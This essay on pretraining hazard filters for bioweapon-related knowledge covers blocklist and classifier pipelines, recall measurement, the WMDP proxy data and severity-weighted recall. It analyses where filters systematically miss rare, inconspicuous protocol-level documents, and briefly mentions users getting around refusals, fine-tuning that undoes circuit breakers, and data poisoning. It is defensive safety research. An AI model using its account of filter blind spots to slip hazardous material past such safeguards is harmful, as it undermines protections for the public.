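# Severity-weighted recall: do hazard filters miss the most dangerous documents?

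## How hazard filters are built and what recall measures

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in hundreds of millions of documents. Some of those documents contain information that could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. A hazard filter scores documents for dangerous content and removes those above a threshold before pretraining begins. Developers judge these filters largely by recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches.

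Developers filter data before training because later safeguards tend to fail. They can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. They can also try to remove the knowledge through further training, called unlearning, but *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) notes that this often leaves some of the harmful content in place or damages other abilities. Safeguards are hardest to maintain in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks training data curation among the state-of-the-art methods for making open models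 resist tampering.

Some companies already filter their pretraining data. OpenAI did so for an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed developers' public statements and found none that explained precisely what the developer had filtered, how much, or how it had evaluated the result. Their own filter is the best documented, and it serves here as the example of how such a system works.

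### One document's path through a filter

O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter to target biology relevant to biological weapons. Its first stage is a blocklist of terms that flag a document for removal or further review. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract scientific keywords from 15,231 relevant papers and then confirm that each keyword, taken alone, related to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in the relevant papers rather than in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

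The filter sends a web page to the next stage only if the page has at least two blocklist matches. For example, an agricultural college's page advising people who keep a few hens about vaccination would go to the next stage if it named Newcastle disease virus and infectious laryngotracheitis virus, two poultry viruses on the list. About 92 per cent of the roughly 410 million web documents in the pretraining corpus have fewer than two matches and go into the training data without further checks.

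The page on hens now goes to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell one kind of text from another. O'Brien and colleagues made theirs by further training ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier splits a long page into chunks and gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1, nominally the probability that the chunk contains the target knowledge. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole page. The threshold was 0.0105, so the page on hens stays in the data only if every chunk scores about 1 per cent or lower. The researchers replaced each removed page with another that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the proportion of scientific text about the same.

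Looking up strings takes almost no computation, and the slower classifier reads only the 8 per cent or so of documents that the blocklist flags, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training. But each stage misses some hazardous documents, and the losses accumulate. If a blocklist flags 95 per cent of the hazardous documents and the classifier then confirms 95 per cent of those, the pipeline catches about 90 per cent.

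O'Brien and colleagues also built a stricter version with no classifier, which removes everything the blocklist flags. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, settled on a classifier alone and ran it on every document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hide single tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model instead of whole documents. They use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

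Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939, which is not necessarily more lenient than 0.0105, because the two thresholds apply to different classifiers whose scores share no common scale. The only way to learn what a threshold does is to count the documents that score above and below it.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a filter runs over 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous, with this result:

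| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 210 (false positives) | 9,690 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

A false negative is a hazardous document that the filter keeps. Recall is the number of true positives divided by the number of hazardous documents, here 90/100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 90/300, or 30 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.45.

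Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, which concerns social media platforms, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that accuracy does not suit problems in which one class is rare. The filter in the table has an accuracy of 97.8 per cent, but a filter that removed nothing would reach 99 per cent. They also criticise F1, because a single summary figure does not show whether a system removes too much or too little.

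Lowering the threshold removes more documents of every kind, so recall rises and precision usually falls. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that used keywords to remove discussion of AI from a corpus, deliberately accepted lower precision for higher recall, and so flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues also preferred to over-filter to reduce false negatives. Rathi and Radford mostly set their threshold where F1 was highest, which balances precision and recall.

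Recall is much harder to check than precision. A reader can check precision by examining a sample of the removed documents, but the misses are among the documents that the filter kept, and in the table only one in every 970 of those is hazardous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had predicted to be severe, and 61 per cent of them were benign. The auditors sampled only documents that the classifier had already scored as harmful, so the audit showed low precision but did not measure false negatives. Wei and colleagues warn that estimating recall naively can require extremely expensive labelling. They propose stratified sampling, in which a classifier sorts the documents into bands and people then label some from each band.

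A developer could test a filter by training the model and seeing what it knows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a bad filter may be discovered only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again from scratch. Developers therefore use a labelled test set, a collection of documents already marked hazardous or harmless, and count how many of the hazardous ones the filter catches. Recall measured this way describes the filter's performance on that collection, and how well it carries over to the open web depends on who assembled the collection and how.

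### Where the labelled documents come from

The most widely used labels in biology come from experts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 3,668 questions in it, of which the 1,273 on biological threats form WMDP-Bio. The test is a proxy (the "P" in WMDP) because a public dataset of truly sensitive material would itself make attackers more capable. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of dangerous knowledge. In biology, they place expert-level virology between schoolbook facts about the cell and working instructions for a weapon, and WMDP-Bio tests that middle range. Two additional experts checked each biology question for sensitive content.

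A proxy document applies the same idea to text. It is close in subject to hazardous material but safe to study, so a researcher can use it in place of the real thing. EleutherAI was one of the organisations behind the filtering study, and its plain-language summary, *Deep Ignorance*, says that using proxies allowed the team to be fairly open about its data and results.

WMDP-Bio comes with two collections of papers from PubMed, the database of biomedical literature. The "forget" collection holds 24,453 papers, including those the experts drew their questions from. The "retain" collection holds 66,360 papers on general biology. The names come from unlearning, which aims to make a model lose the first kind of knowledge and keep the second. The collections work equally well as positive and negative examples for a filter, and O'Brien and colleagues used them this way.

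The forget and retain collections have two weaknesses for this purpose. Li and colleagues kept the retain collection clean partly by excluding papers that matched keywords for the hazardous topics, which probably makes the two collections easier to tell apart by vocabulary than hazardous and harmless web pages are. The label is also only yes or no. A paper belongs to the forget collection because of its connection with the test, regardless of how much it would help anyone.

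There is some evidence that the proxy works. While writing the test, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested two language models on these questions before and after unlearning, and each model scored about as well on them as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that WMDP-Bio measures what a model knows. It is much less direct evidence that the proxy papers are a good test of filters, because the comparison used exam questions and a filter has to recognise documents.

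O'Brien and colleagues also note that nearly all of the expert-labelled documents are scientific papers, while the same knowledge could appear on the web as a lecture, a news article or an exam. To fill this gap, they had one language model rewrite every proxy paper in those three forms and another label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. The resulting test set has 10,809 positives: 2,444 original papers, 7,338 rewrites and 1,027 web documents. About two thirds of the positives used to calculate recall are therefore machine paraphrases of papers. The web documents came only from pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so they cannot be used to measure what the blocklist misses.

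Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they generated both classes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a "helpful-only" version of the same model answered questions from WMDP to produce the harmful ones. Such test sets are easy to make, but every document in them is an answer to an exam question. When Chen and colleagues added the classifier with the best F1 score as a second step, the filter got worse, which led them to suspect that real pretraining documents differ from their synthetic ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a similar gap in a tool that screens conversations, where real exchanges often fall into grey areas that synthetic data captures badly.

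### Uplift and severity

All of these labels record whether a document is hazardous, but not how dangerous it is. Researchers use the word uplift for the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that a text or a model provides. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Uplift is measured against what a person could have done without the text, so a page that repeats common knowledge provides next to none, however alarming its subject. A document's severity is the uplift it would provide if a model learned from it.

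Documents on the same subject can vary widely in severity. As a harmless example, suppose that growing yeast were dangerous and a filter had to remove whatever would teach a model to do it. A newspaper reports that wild yeast has spoiled the beer at three breweries. A review article summarizes twenty years of research on how yeast strains differ and what conditions favour them. A laboratory protocol gives the recipe for the growth medium, the temperature, the incubation time and what to try if the culture fails. A test set with yes-or-no labels could mark all three as hazardous. But the newspaper story would barely help someone grow yeast, while the review would help a person with some training choose a strain, and the protocol would let a beginner start growing it. A document like the protocol, which gives working procedure (steps, quantities, troubleshooting) rather than general discussion,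 is called a protocol-level document.

Li and colleagues made a similar distinction when they collected texts on computer security. They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for procedural detail and kept only those that scored 9 or more, which excluded passages that discussed hacking without enough detail to act on. They describe no such grading for the biology papers.

For now, people or models judge a text's severity by reading it, and that judgement is only loosely linked to what a model learns from the text. Rathi and Radford say that their classifier detects medical knowledge only as a proxy for the data that build medical ability, and that some texts build the ability without containing the knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

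Recall counts all positives equally, regardless of severity. Suppose the yeast filter is tested on 100 positives: 70 news stories, 25 reviews and 5 protocols. If it misses five documents, its recall is 95 per cent whether those five are news stories or protocols. If they are the protocols, the filter has let through every document that a beginner could work from. A recall of 95 per cent guarantees that the filter caught at least one protocol only when protocols make up more than 5 per cent of the positives.

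One position is that ordinary recall is enough if the developer also tests the trained model, because a model that cannot answer the test questions has evidently learned little from the documents the filter missed. The opposing position is that developers must weight each miss by its severity, because a few protocol-level documents could provide most of the uplift in the corpus.

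## The case for trusting ordinary recall

A developer can accept that missing one protocol matters more than missing fifty news stories and still trust ordinary recall, for two reasons. Technical documents should be the easiest for a filter to recognise, so it will rarely miss a protocol. If it does miss important documents, testing the trained model should reveal the damage. Most of the evidence on both points comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who published scores for their filter and then trained language models on the text it kept.

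### A recall of 98 per cent

The researchers' blocklist alone caught 98.02 per cent of the positives in a test set of proxy papers and machine rewrites of them. When they added labelled web pages, recall was 98.21 per cent. Precision was much lower, at 58.28 per cent on the first set and 44.02 per cent on the second.

The informative recall figure is the first set's 98.02 per cent. The second set adds almost nothing, because the blocklist had already flagged every web page added to it. Both sets therefore have about 194 misses, which is 1.98 per cent of the 9,782 positives in the first and 1.79 per cent of the 10,809 in the second. Precision is lower in the second set for the same reason, since every harmless web page in it counts as a false positive.

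A recall that high limits how badly the filter can do on any sizeable group of documents. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the positives, and overall recall is *R*. Recall within the group is lowest when every miss falls inside it, at 1 − (1 − *R*)/*p*. If protocols were 10 per cent of the positives in this test set, the blocklist would catch at least 80 per cent of them. At 5 per cent that minimum drops to 60 per cent, and at 2 per cent it drops to about 1 per cent. Overall recall therefore guarantees a useful minimum for common kinds of document but almost nothing for rare ones, where recall depends on which documents the filter tends to miss.

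High recall also did little harm to general performance. The blocklist alone removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in the annealing phase, a shorter final phase that uses more scientific and instructional text. Much of this text was harmless. Even with the classifier as a second check, the filter removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short. Yet the model trained on what the blocklist left in averaged 55.53 per cent on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, against 56.05 per cent for the unfiltered model. A developer who can discard this much harmless text with so small a drop in performance has little reason to settle for lower recall.

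These recall figures are for the blocklist alone. Recall for the blocklist and classifier together is probably somewhat lower, because the classifier misses some documents. The best evidence of what the classifier let back in comes from the trained models.

### Why technical documents should be easy to catch

A filter that looks for rare terms has more chances to catch a specialised document than a general one, because the specialised document contains more of those terms. A newspaper story about spoiled beer might mention one strain of yeast, while a review names dozens, and a laboratory protocol has to name the strain, the growth medium and the reagents.

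O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist in a way that favours such documents. They instructed the language model that extracted the keywords to prefer terms "rare or nonexistent outside of scientific literature" and to skip words that the pandemic had made common. A random sample of 100 terms from the finished list includes many virus names, but also a standard cell-growth medium, an enzyme for copying DNA and a commercial kit for extracting it. Methods sections normally list ordinary laboratory supplies like these.

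The two-term rule increases the advantage. Suppose, as a simplification, that blocklist terms occur independently and that documents of a certain kind contain λ of them on average. The chance that one of these documents contains fewer than two terms, so that the filter misses it, is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). This is 41 per cent for news stories with an average of two terms, 4 per cent for documents with an average of five, and about 1 in 2,000 for papers with an average of ten. Real terms cluster, so the filter would miss more of the documents with many terms on average than this formula predicts, but it should still miss them far less often than those with few.

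If severity rises with technical density, the filter's misses should be mostly documents of little use to anyone. Severity-weighted recall would then be higher than ordinary recall, and 98 per cent would understate how well the filter protects against the worst documents. This is the most ambitious claim a defender of ordinary recall can make, because the worry about severity is that ordinary recall overstates that protection.

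The published data are consistent with this argument but don't establish it. Most of the annealing documents that the filters removed came from Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and a sample of those consisted largely of biomedical, public health and virology papers. But we can't tell from the removed papers what the filters left in. More importantly, the argument holds only if severity rises with the density of rare terms, and O'Brien and colleagues did not grade their documents by severity. The link is plausible when comparing a news story with a research paper, but less obvious when comparing two technical documents, one much more useful than the other, which is the comparison that matters most here.

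### What the trained models had learned

Testing the trained model avoids some of these difficulties because it requires no labelled documents and no assumption about which ones the filter missed. If the model learned the relevant facts from documents that got through, it should be able to answer questions about those facts.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filtering. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers used two stricter versions. For the "robust" version, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. They discarded the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models answered correctly,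 which left 868. The "cloze" version has 1,076 questions and presents each answer to the model separately. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

| Filter, in both phases of training | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | Average of the two | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
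| Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |

Filtering brought the model down to the level of guessing on the cloze version. On the robust version, it removed 7.6 of the 18 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. With 868 questions the standard error is about 1.6 points, so luck does not explain the remaining 10 or so. Some of them may reflect knowledge from missed documents. Some may come from general biology that the filter was never meant to remove, and some from skill at comparing options, which would explain why the advantage disappears on the cloze version, where the model cannot compare them. But the cloze version is also harder for every model, so a little surviving knowledge could easily fail to show up there. Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat larger model with much more training, scored 64.63 per cent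 on the robust version and 46.28 per cent on the cloze one.

The last two rows of the table show that, in the annealing phase, the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent, clearing almost half of what the blocklist had flagged. The average score on biological threats rose by 0.6 of a point, which is within sampling error. If many of the restored documents had been useful, the score should have risen further.

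However, these were the documents that the classifier considered least like the proxy papers. Their harmlessness is good evidence that the classifier can recognise harmless documents, but weaker evidence about whether both stages miss hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a far more permissive classifier threshold, 0.5 instead of 0.0105, which removed only 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents. They left this model out of their comparison of filters. Including it could have shown how far recall can fall before a model begins to relearn the subject.

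They did check whether the low scores reflected missing knowledge, since a filtered model might also do badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. They gave an unfiltered model and a filtered one further training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that they had first screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust version, and the gap between them remained.

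The knowledge could also have been present but dormant, in which case a little further training should revive it. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models were slow to acquire the knowledge even when the researchers trained them on the proxy papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens.

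O'Brien and colleagues infer from the near-random scores that their filters have "sufficiently high recall". They did not measure recall on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. The great merit of the inference is that it rests on errors a real filter made on real web text, so nobody had to guess which documents it would miss. If it had missed mainly the documents that teach the tested facts, the scores would have stayed high.

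### When the labels are wrong

One successful filter does not show how much error a developer can tolerate. Two groups have studied this by deliberately making filters worse or by using labels they knew were imperfect.

Rathi and Radford started from their best token classifier, which disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. They then randomly flipped some of its decisions between medical and non-medical; flipping one in ten raises the error rate to about 19 per cent. At each error rate they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters and measured the "compute slowdown", which is how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered one would need to predict medical text equally well. With the unaltered classifier, the slowdown for their largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, was more than 7,000-fold when the filter hid individual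 tokens and about 30-fold when it removed whole documents.

When the classifier was good, even a small rise in its random error rate made filtering much less effective. Further errors mattered less once the classifier was already bad. This seems to conflict with the view that a few misses are harmless. But the errors included both missed medical text and wrongly hidden harmless text, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

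Rathi and Radford also conclude that a poor classifier can still make an effective filter if the developer sets it for very high recall and has enough computation. They lowered the classifier's threshold so that it hid progressively more tokens, and again trained models of increasing size. Aggressive filtering made models worse at everything, but it hurt their medical ability more, and larger models could recover their other abilities from the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues followed the same policy of over-filtering, and the result supports recall as the measure to increase.

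Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, are less optimistic. They use filtering mainly as a baseline for a method of their own, which directs hazardous knowledge into one part of a model so that the developer can delete that part after training. In their first experiment they trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish played the role of the hazardous knowledge, and the researchers let a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories past the filter. The model's ability to predict Spanish improved quickly as soon as a few stories got through. (A few is relative: 1 per cent of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens.)

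Their second experiment was more favourable to filtering. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and each article received only one topic, so any biology in an article on medicine or farming could stay in the data. Even so, the filtered model was no better at predicting biology articles than an unfiltered model trained with 5 per cent of the computation. That is about a 20-fold slowdown, close to the 30-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford obtained for documents. When they also removed all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent computation fell only from 5 to 4 per cent.

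Leaks mattered much more for Spanish than for biology, probably because any Spanish story teaches much the same grammar and common words, so a model can learn a lot from a small sample. Biological facts are scattered, and an article on ferns will not teach a model about kidneys. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. That is encouraging if the filter catches the subset, but worrying if it misses part of it, because the missed documents may be the only source of the knowledge that the model needs.

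These experiments show how much a topic-wide leak matters, but they don't resolve the worry about severity, because none of them tests a filter that catches the news stories and misses the protocols. In the flipping experiment, Rathi and Radford chose the errors at random. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues set the misses as a share of all the Spanish stories and describe no selection by content. Selection would have made little difference there, since simple children's stories are all about equally informative. The errors on Wikipedia were systematic, but they followed the main topic of the article, and there is no sign that they were more common in the most informative passages.

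In another, more relevant experiment, Rathi and Radford used a model with only 13 million parameters to build weak classifiers, then trained a much larger classifier on their labels. The errors in such labels are systematic because they reflect what the small model classifies poorly. The larger classifier overcame these errors when it classified tokens, but when it classified whole documents, it did consistently worse than the weak classifier that supplied its labels. The experiment compared only classifiers, and it does not establish that the difficult documents were the informative ones. But most hazard filters classify whole documents, and in this experiment a larger document classifier did not overcome the systematic errors in its labels.

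Researchers also disagree about how filtering's effectiveness changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size throughout the range they tested. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. As an example, they note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of malicious documents in training data, which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They infer that larger models require more accurate filters. If they are right, a recall that is sufficient for a model with 7 billion parameters may be too low for a much larger one.

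### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

The experiments with imperfect labels do not settle the matter, so the case for ordinary recall depends heavily on the WMDP-Bio scores. But WMDP-Bio mostly tests factual knowledge. One question asks which of several gene-delivery viruses works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure a model's ability to assist with biological weapons, which may involve other skills, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

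In the example where growing yeast is dangerous, a test in the style of WMDP-Bio would include questions about which sugars a strain ferments or which gene makes it tolerate alcohol, but not about what to do when the culture has failed to grow by the second day. A model that had learned from a missed protocol might be able to answer that last question and still do badly on the test, because one protocol contains the answers to few of the test's questions. If it contained the answers to five of the 868 questions in the robust version, the score would rise by at most 0.6 of a point, well within the standard error of 1.6. The test can detect a broad leak of knowledge about a subject, but it could miss the effect of a single excellent document.

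The test also has the same defect as ordinary recall, because it counts every question equally. An average over hundreds of facts or thousands of documents is a poor way to find one dangerous skill. The experiments that measure how well a model predicts medical or biological text have the same problem, since they average over every token.

The models were also weak to begin with. The unfiltered model answered 43 per cent of the robust questions correctly, while other open models of roughly similar size scored between 52 and 65 per cent. A model that struggles with the facts probably has little grasp of procedure either. A better test might therefore have found no difference in procedural skill between the filtered and unfiltered models, because even the unfiltered model had little skill to lose.

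Rathi and Radford have evidence that models with similar exam scores can differ considerably when they have to explain something. They filtered medical documents from some models' training data and medical tokens from others'. Both kinds of model scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers then asked the models to write answers to health questions that people commonly search for, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Filtering tokens made the answers at least ten times less correct than an unfiltered model's, while filtering documents had a smaller effect.

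A defender of ordinary recall could reply that facts and procedures come from the same documents. A protocol for growing yeast names the strain, the sugar and the temperature, so a model that had learned from many protocols would also have picked up many such facts. Scores at the level of guessing on factual questions therefore make it unlikely that a large amount of procedural text got through the filter. This argument seems right for a large amount of text, but it does not rule out a handful of documents, which is the case the critics have in mind.

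A defender can add that a handful of documents should not teach a model much. The pretraining corpus contained hundreds of millions of others, and a model without background knowledge of a field will struggle to learn from one isolated protocol. This argument is persuasive for small models, but it conflicts with the warnings that larger ones may learn from few samples. There is also some evidence that missing background is less of an obstacle than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of proxy papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Reading a passage is easier than remembering it from training, but the result shows that a model can use specialised text in a field its developers have tried to keep out of its training.

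The best reply is to improve the test. A developer worried that a model has learned a procedure can ask it for written answers about procedures, including how to correct failed steps. This would measure whether the model has learned the procedure, whereas weighting documents by severity relies on a guess about what a model would learn from them. Rathi and Radford's written answers show that such tests are feasible for a harmless subject, and a developer could in principle run them privately on a hazardous one.

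Better tests would repair much of the argument for ordinary recall, but they can only be run once the model has been trained, and the model must be capable enough for its scores to be informative. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models were too weak for the medical exams to show whether filtering had worked, and Shilov and colleagues did not use WMDP because their models were too small to give meaningful results. A developer therefore cannot use a trial run with a small model to find out whether the filter missed a protocol. Before the full training run begins, the developer has to judge the filter by the documents it catches and misses.

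## Why the most dangerous documents may be the likeliest to be missed

Overall recall is a weighted average. Suppose a developer sorts the hazardous documents in a labelled test set into tiers by severity. If *p* is the share of those documents that belong to a tier, and *r* is the filter's recall within that tier, then

overall recall = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃ + …

Each *r* is the recall for one tier, and its weight depends only on how common that tier is. In the example where growing yeast is dangerous, suppose that 69 per cent of the positives are news stories, 30 per cent are reviews and 1 per cent are laboratory protocols, the most dangerous tier. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the news stories and reviews but none of the protocols has an overall recall of 0.69 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0, or 98 per cent, which is only one percentage point lower than if it had caught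 every protocol.

A developer who compared filters by overall recall could therefore choose the worse one. A rival filter that catches every protocol and 97.5 per cent of everything else has an overall recall of 97.5 per cent, half a point below the first filter's. Fine-tuning a filter for overall recall has the same bias. Raising recall on news stories by one point adds 0.69 of a point to the total, while the same improvement on protocols adds 0.01.

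This arithmetic shows only what is possible. If a filter missed documents at random, it would catch protocols as often as anything else. It might catch them more often, because technical documents tend to contain more of the rare terms on a blocklist. The filter would do worse on protocols only if its errors were systematic, and the best-studied examples of such errors come from medicine.

### Hidden groups in X-rays

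Medical classifiers usually learn from coarse labels. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look different and carry different risks. A test set that records only the diagnosis cannot show that a classifier does badly on one kind of tumour. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification and report performance gaps of up to 20 per cent on clinically important groups.

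One of their examples is a classifier that detects hip fractures. Its sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 98.1 per cent on 643 fractures. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The classifier had caught all the moderately displaced ones but only 90.0 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6 per cent of the total, so their low recall lowered the overall figure by only about half a percentage point. Yet these are presumably the fractures a doctor is most likely to overlook without help.

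The collapsed-lung results are closer to the worry about protocols. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and the usual treatment is a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. About 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the drain, so it did worst on the patients who still needed treatment.

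Oakden-Rayner and colleagues associate such gaps with four conditions:

- The group is rare.
- Its labels are unreliable.
- The features that distinguish it are subtle.
- The classifier relies on something that merely tends to accompany the class, as a drain accompanies a collapsed lung.

Rarity alone does not make a classifier do worse on a group of cases. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", metal hardware such as plates and screws accounted for only 11 per cent of the abnormal cases, but the classifier's AUC on them was 0.98, against 0.91 overall. Its AUC on degenerative joint disease was only 0.76, although this was the most common of the three groups examined. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60 per cent of it as abnormal. A hazard filter should likewise catch a rare protocol if it is as conspicuous to the filter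 as a metal plate is on an X-ray.

Rarity can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on a less conspicuous group, and Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) explain why in *No Subclass Left Behind*. Standard training minimises average error, so it gives up accuracy on a small group whenever this improves the results on a large one. They construct a case in which each class has a common and a rare group, and the rare group makes up a share α of the class. As α approaches zero, a standard classifier's accuracy on the rare group falls towards zero roughly in proportion. A classifier trained to do as well as possible on its worst group approaches perfect accuracy on both, so the rare examples are learnable. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish this from inherent hardness, where a group resembles the opposite class so closely that any classifier would struggle.

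### Which conditions apply to protocols

Protocols are very probably rare among hazardous documents, since many more people write about a dangerous subject than publish working instructions for it.

The most dangerous documents may also be hard to distinguish from harmless ones. A protocol for growing a dangerous yeast would share much with one for growing baker's yeast, including the medium, glassware, temperature and advice on contamination. The main difference might be the name of the strain. A newspaper story about the dangerous yeast would probably mention the danger in every paragraph. The protocol is far more useful than the story to someone who wants to do harm, but a classifier may be more likely to label it as harmless laboratory work.

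It is less clear whether the labels are unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues instructed the language model that labelled their web pages to mark borderline texts as hazardous, which should have reduced the number of hazardous pages it labelled harmless. Any that remained would be hard to notice, however. If the model labels a hazardous protocol harmless and the filter keeps it, the test counts that as a correct decision and leaves the protocol out of the recall calculation. Such errors are most likely when the labelling model and the filter tend to misclassify the same documents.

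There are also possible counterparts to the chest drain in the data that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier. The published counts imply the shares in the last column, which the researchers do not report themselves:

| Training documents | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled documents, mostly papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Machine rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
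| Web pages | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |

The rewrites are mostly hazardous because the researchers made three versions of every proxy paper but rewrote only a sample of the harmless ones. A classifier could therefore reduce its training error by treating machine-rewritten style as a sign of hazard and web-page style as a sign of safety. The second shortcut is partly justified, since most web pages that the blocklist flags are harmless. But it would make the classifier more likely to miss a hazardous protocol posted on a web page, much as the absence of a drain made an untreated patient easier to miss.

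Nobody can tell from the counts whether the classifier learned either shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues included the web pages so that it would not be trained on scientific papers alone. They set its threshold at about 1 per cent, so the filter removes even pages that only slightly resemble the proxy papers. They report that this removes about 5 per cent of the annealing set, but they do not give the classifier's recall for each kind of document.

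### Searching for weak groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways a developer can look for hidden stratification. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label every test document by group, but this works only for groups they think of. Alternatively, someone can read the classifier's errors and look for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. Reading errors takes less work, but a reader may overlook a group that appears only once or twice. Finally, the developer can have an algorithm sort the test examples into groups and then compare performance across them.

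Recent work has made automatic sorting more useful. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied it to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They used a general-purpose image model to convert each picture into a list of numbers, combined these with the classifier's predictions, and sorted the pictures into 15 groups by similarity. On the chest X-rays, this consistently found groups with accuracy below 60 per cent, while most groups were at around 90 per cent. Dividing the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low.

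Their most striking result was a group of 738 skin lesions, 721 benign and 17 malignant, on which accuracy was only 5 per cent. That means about 700 errors, of which at most 17 could have been missed malignancies, so nearly all were false alarms. A developer who applied the method to a hazard filter might likewise find a large group of harmless pages that the filter removes, such as news about the pandemic. To find missed protocols, the developer would do better to sort only the hazardous documents into groups and calculate recall for each.

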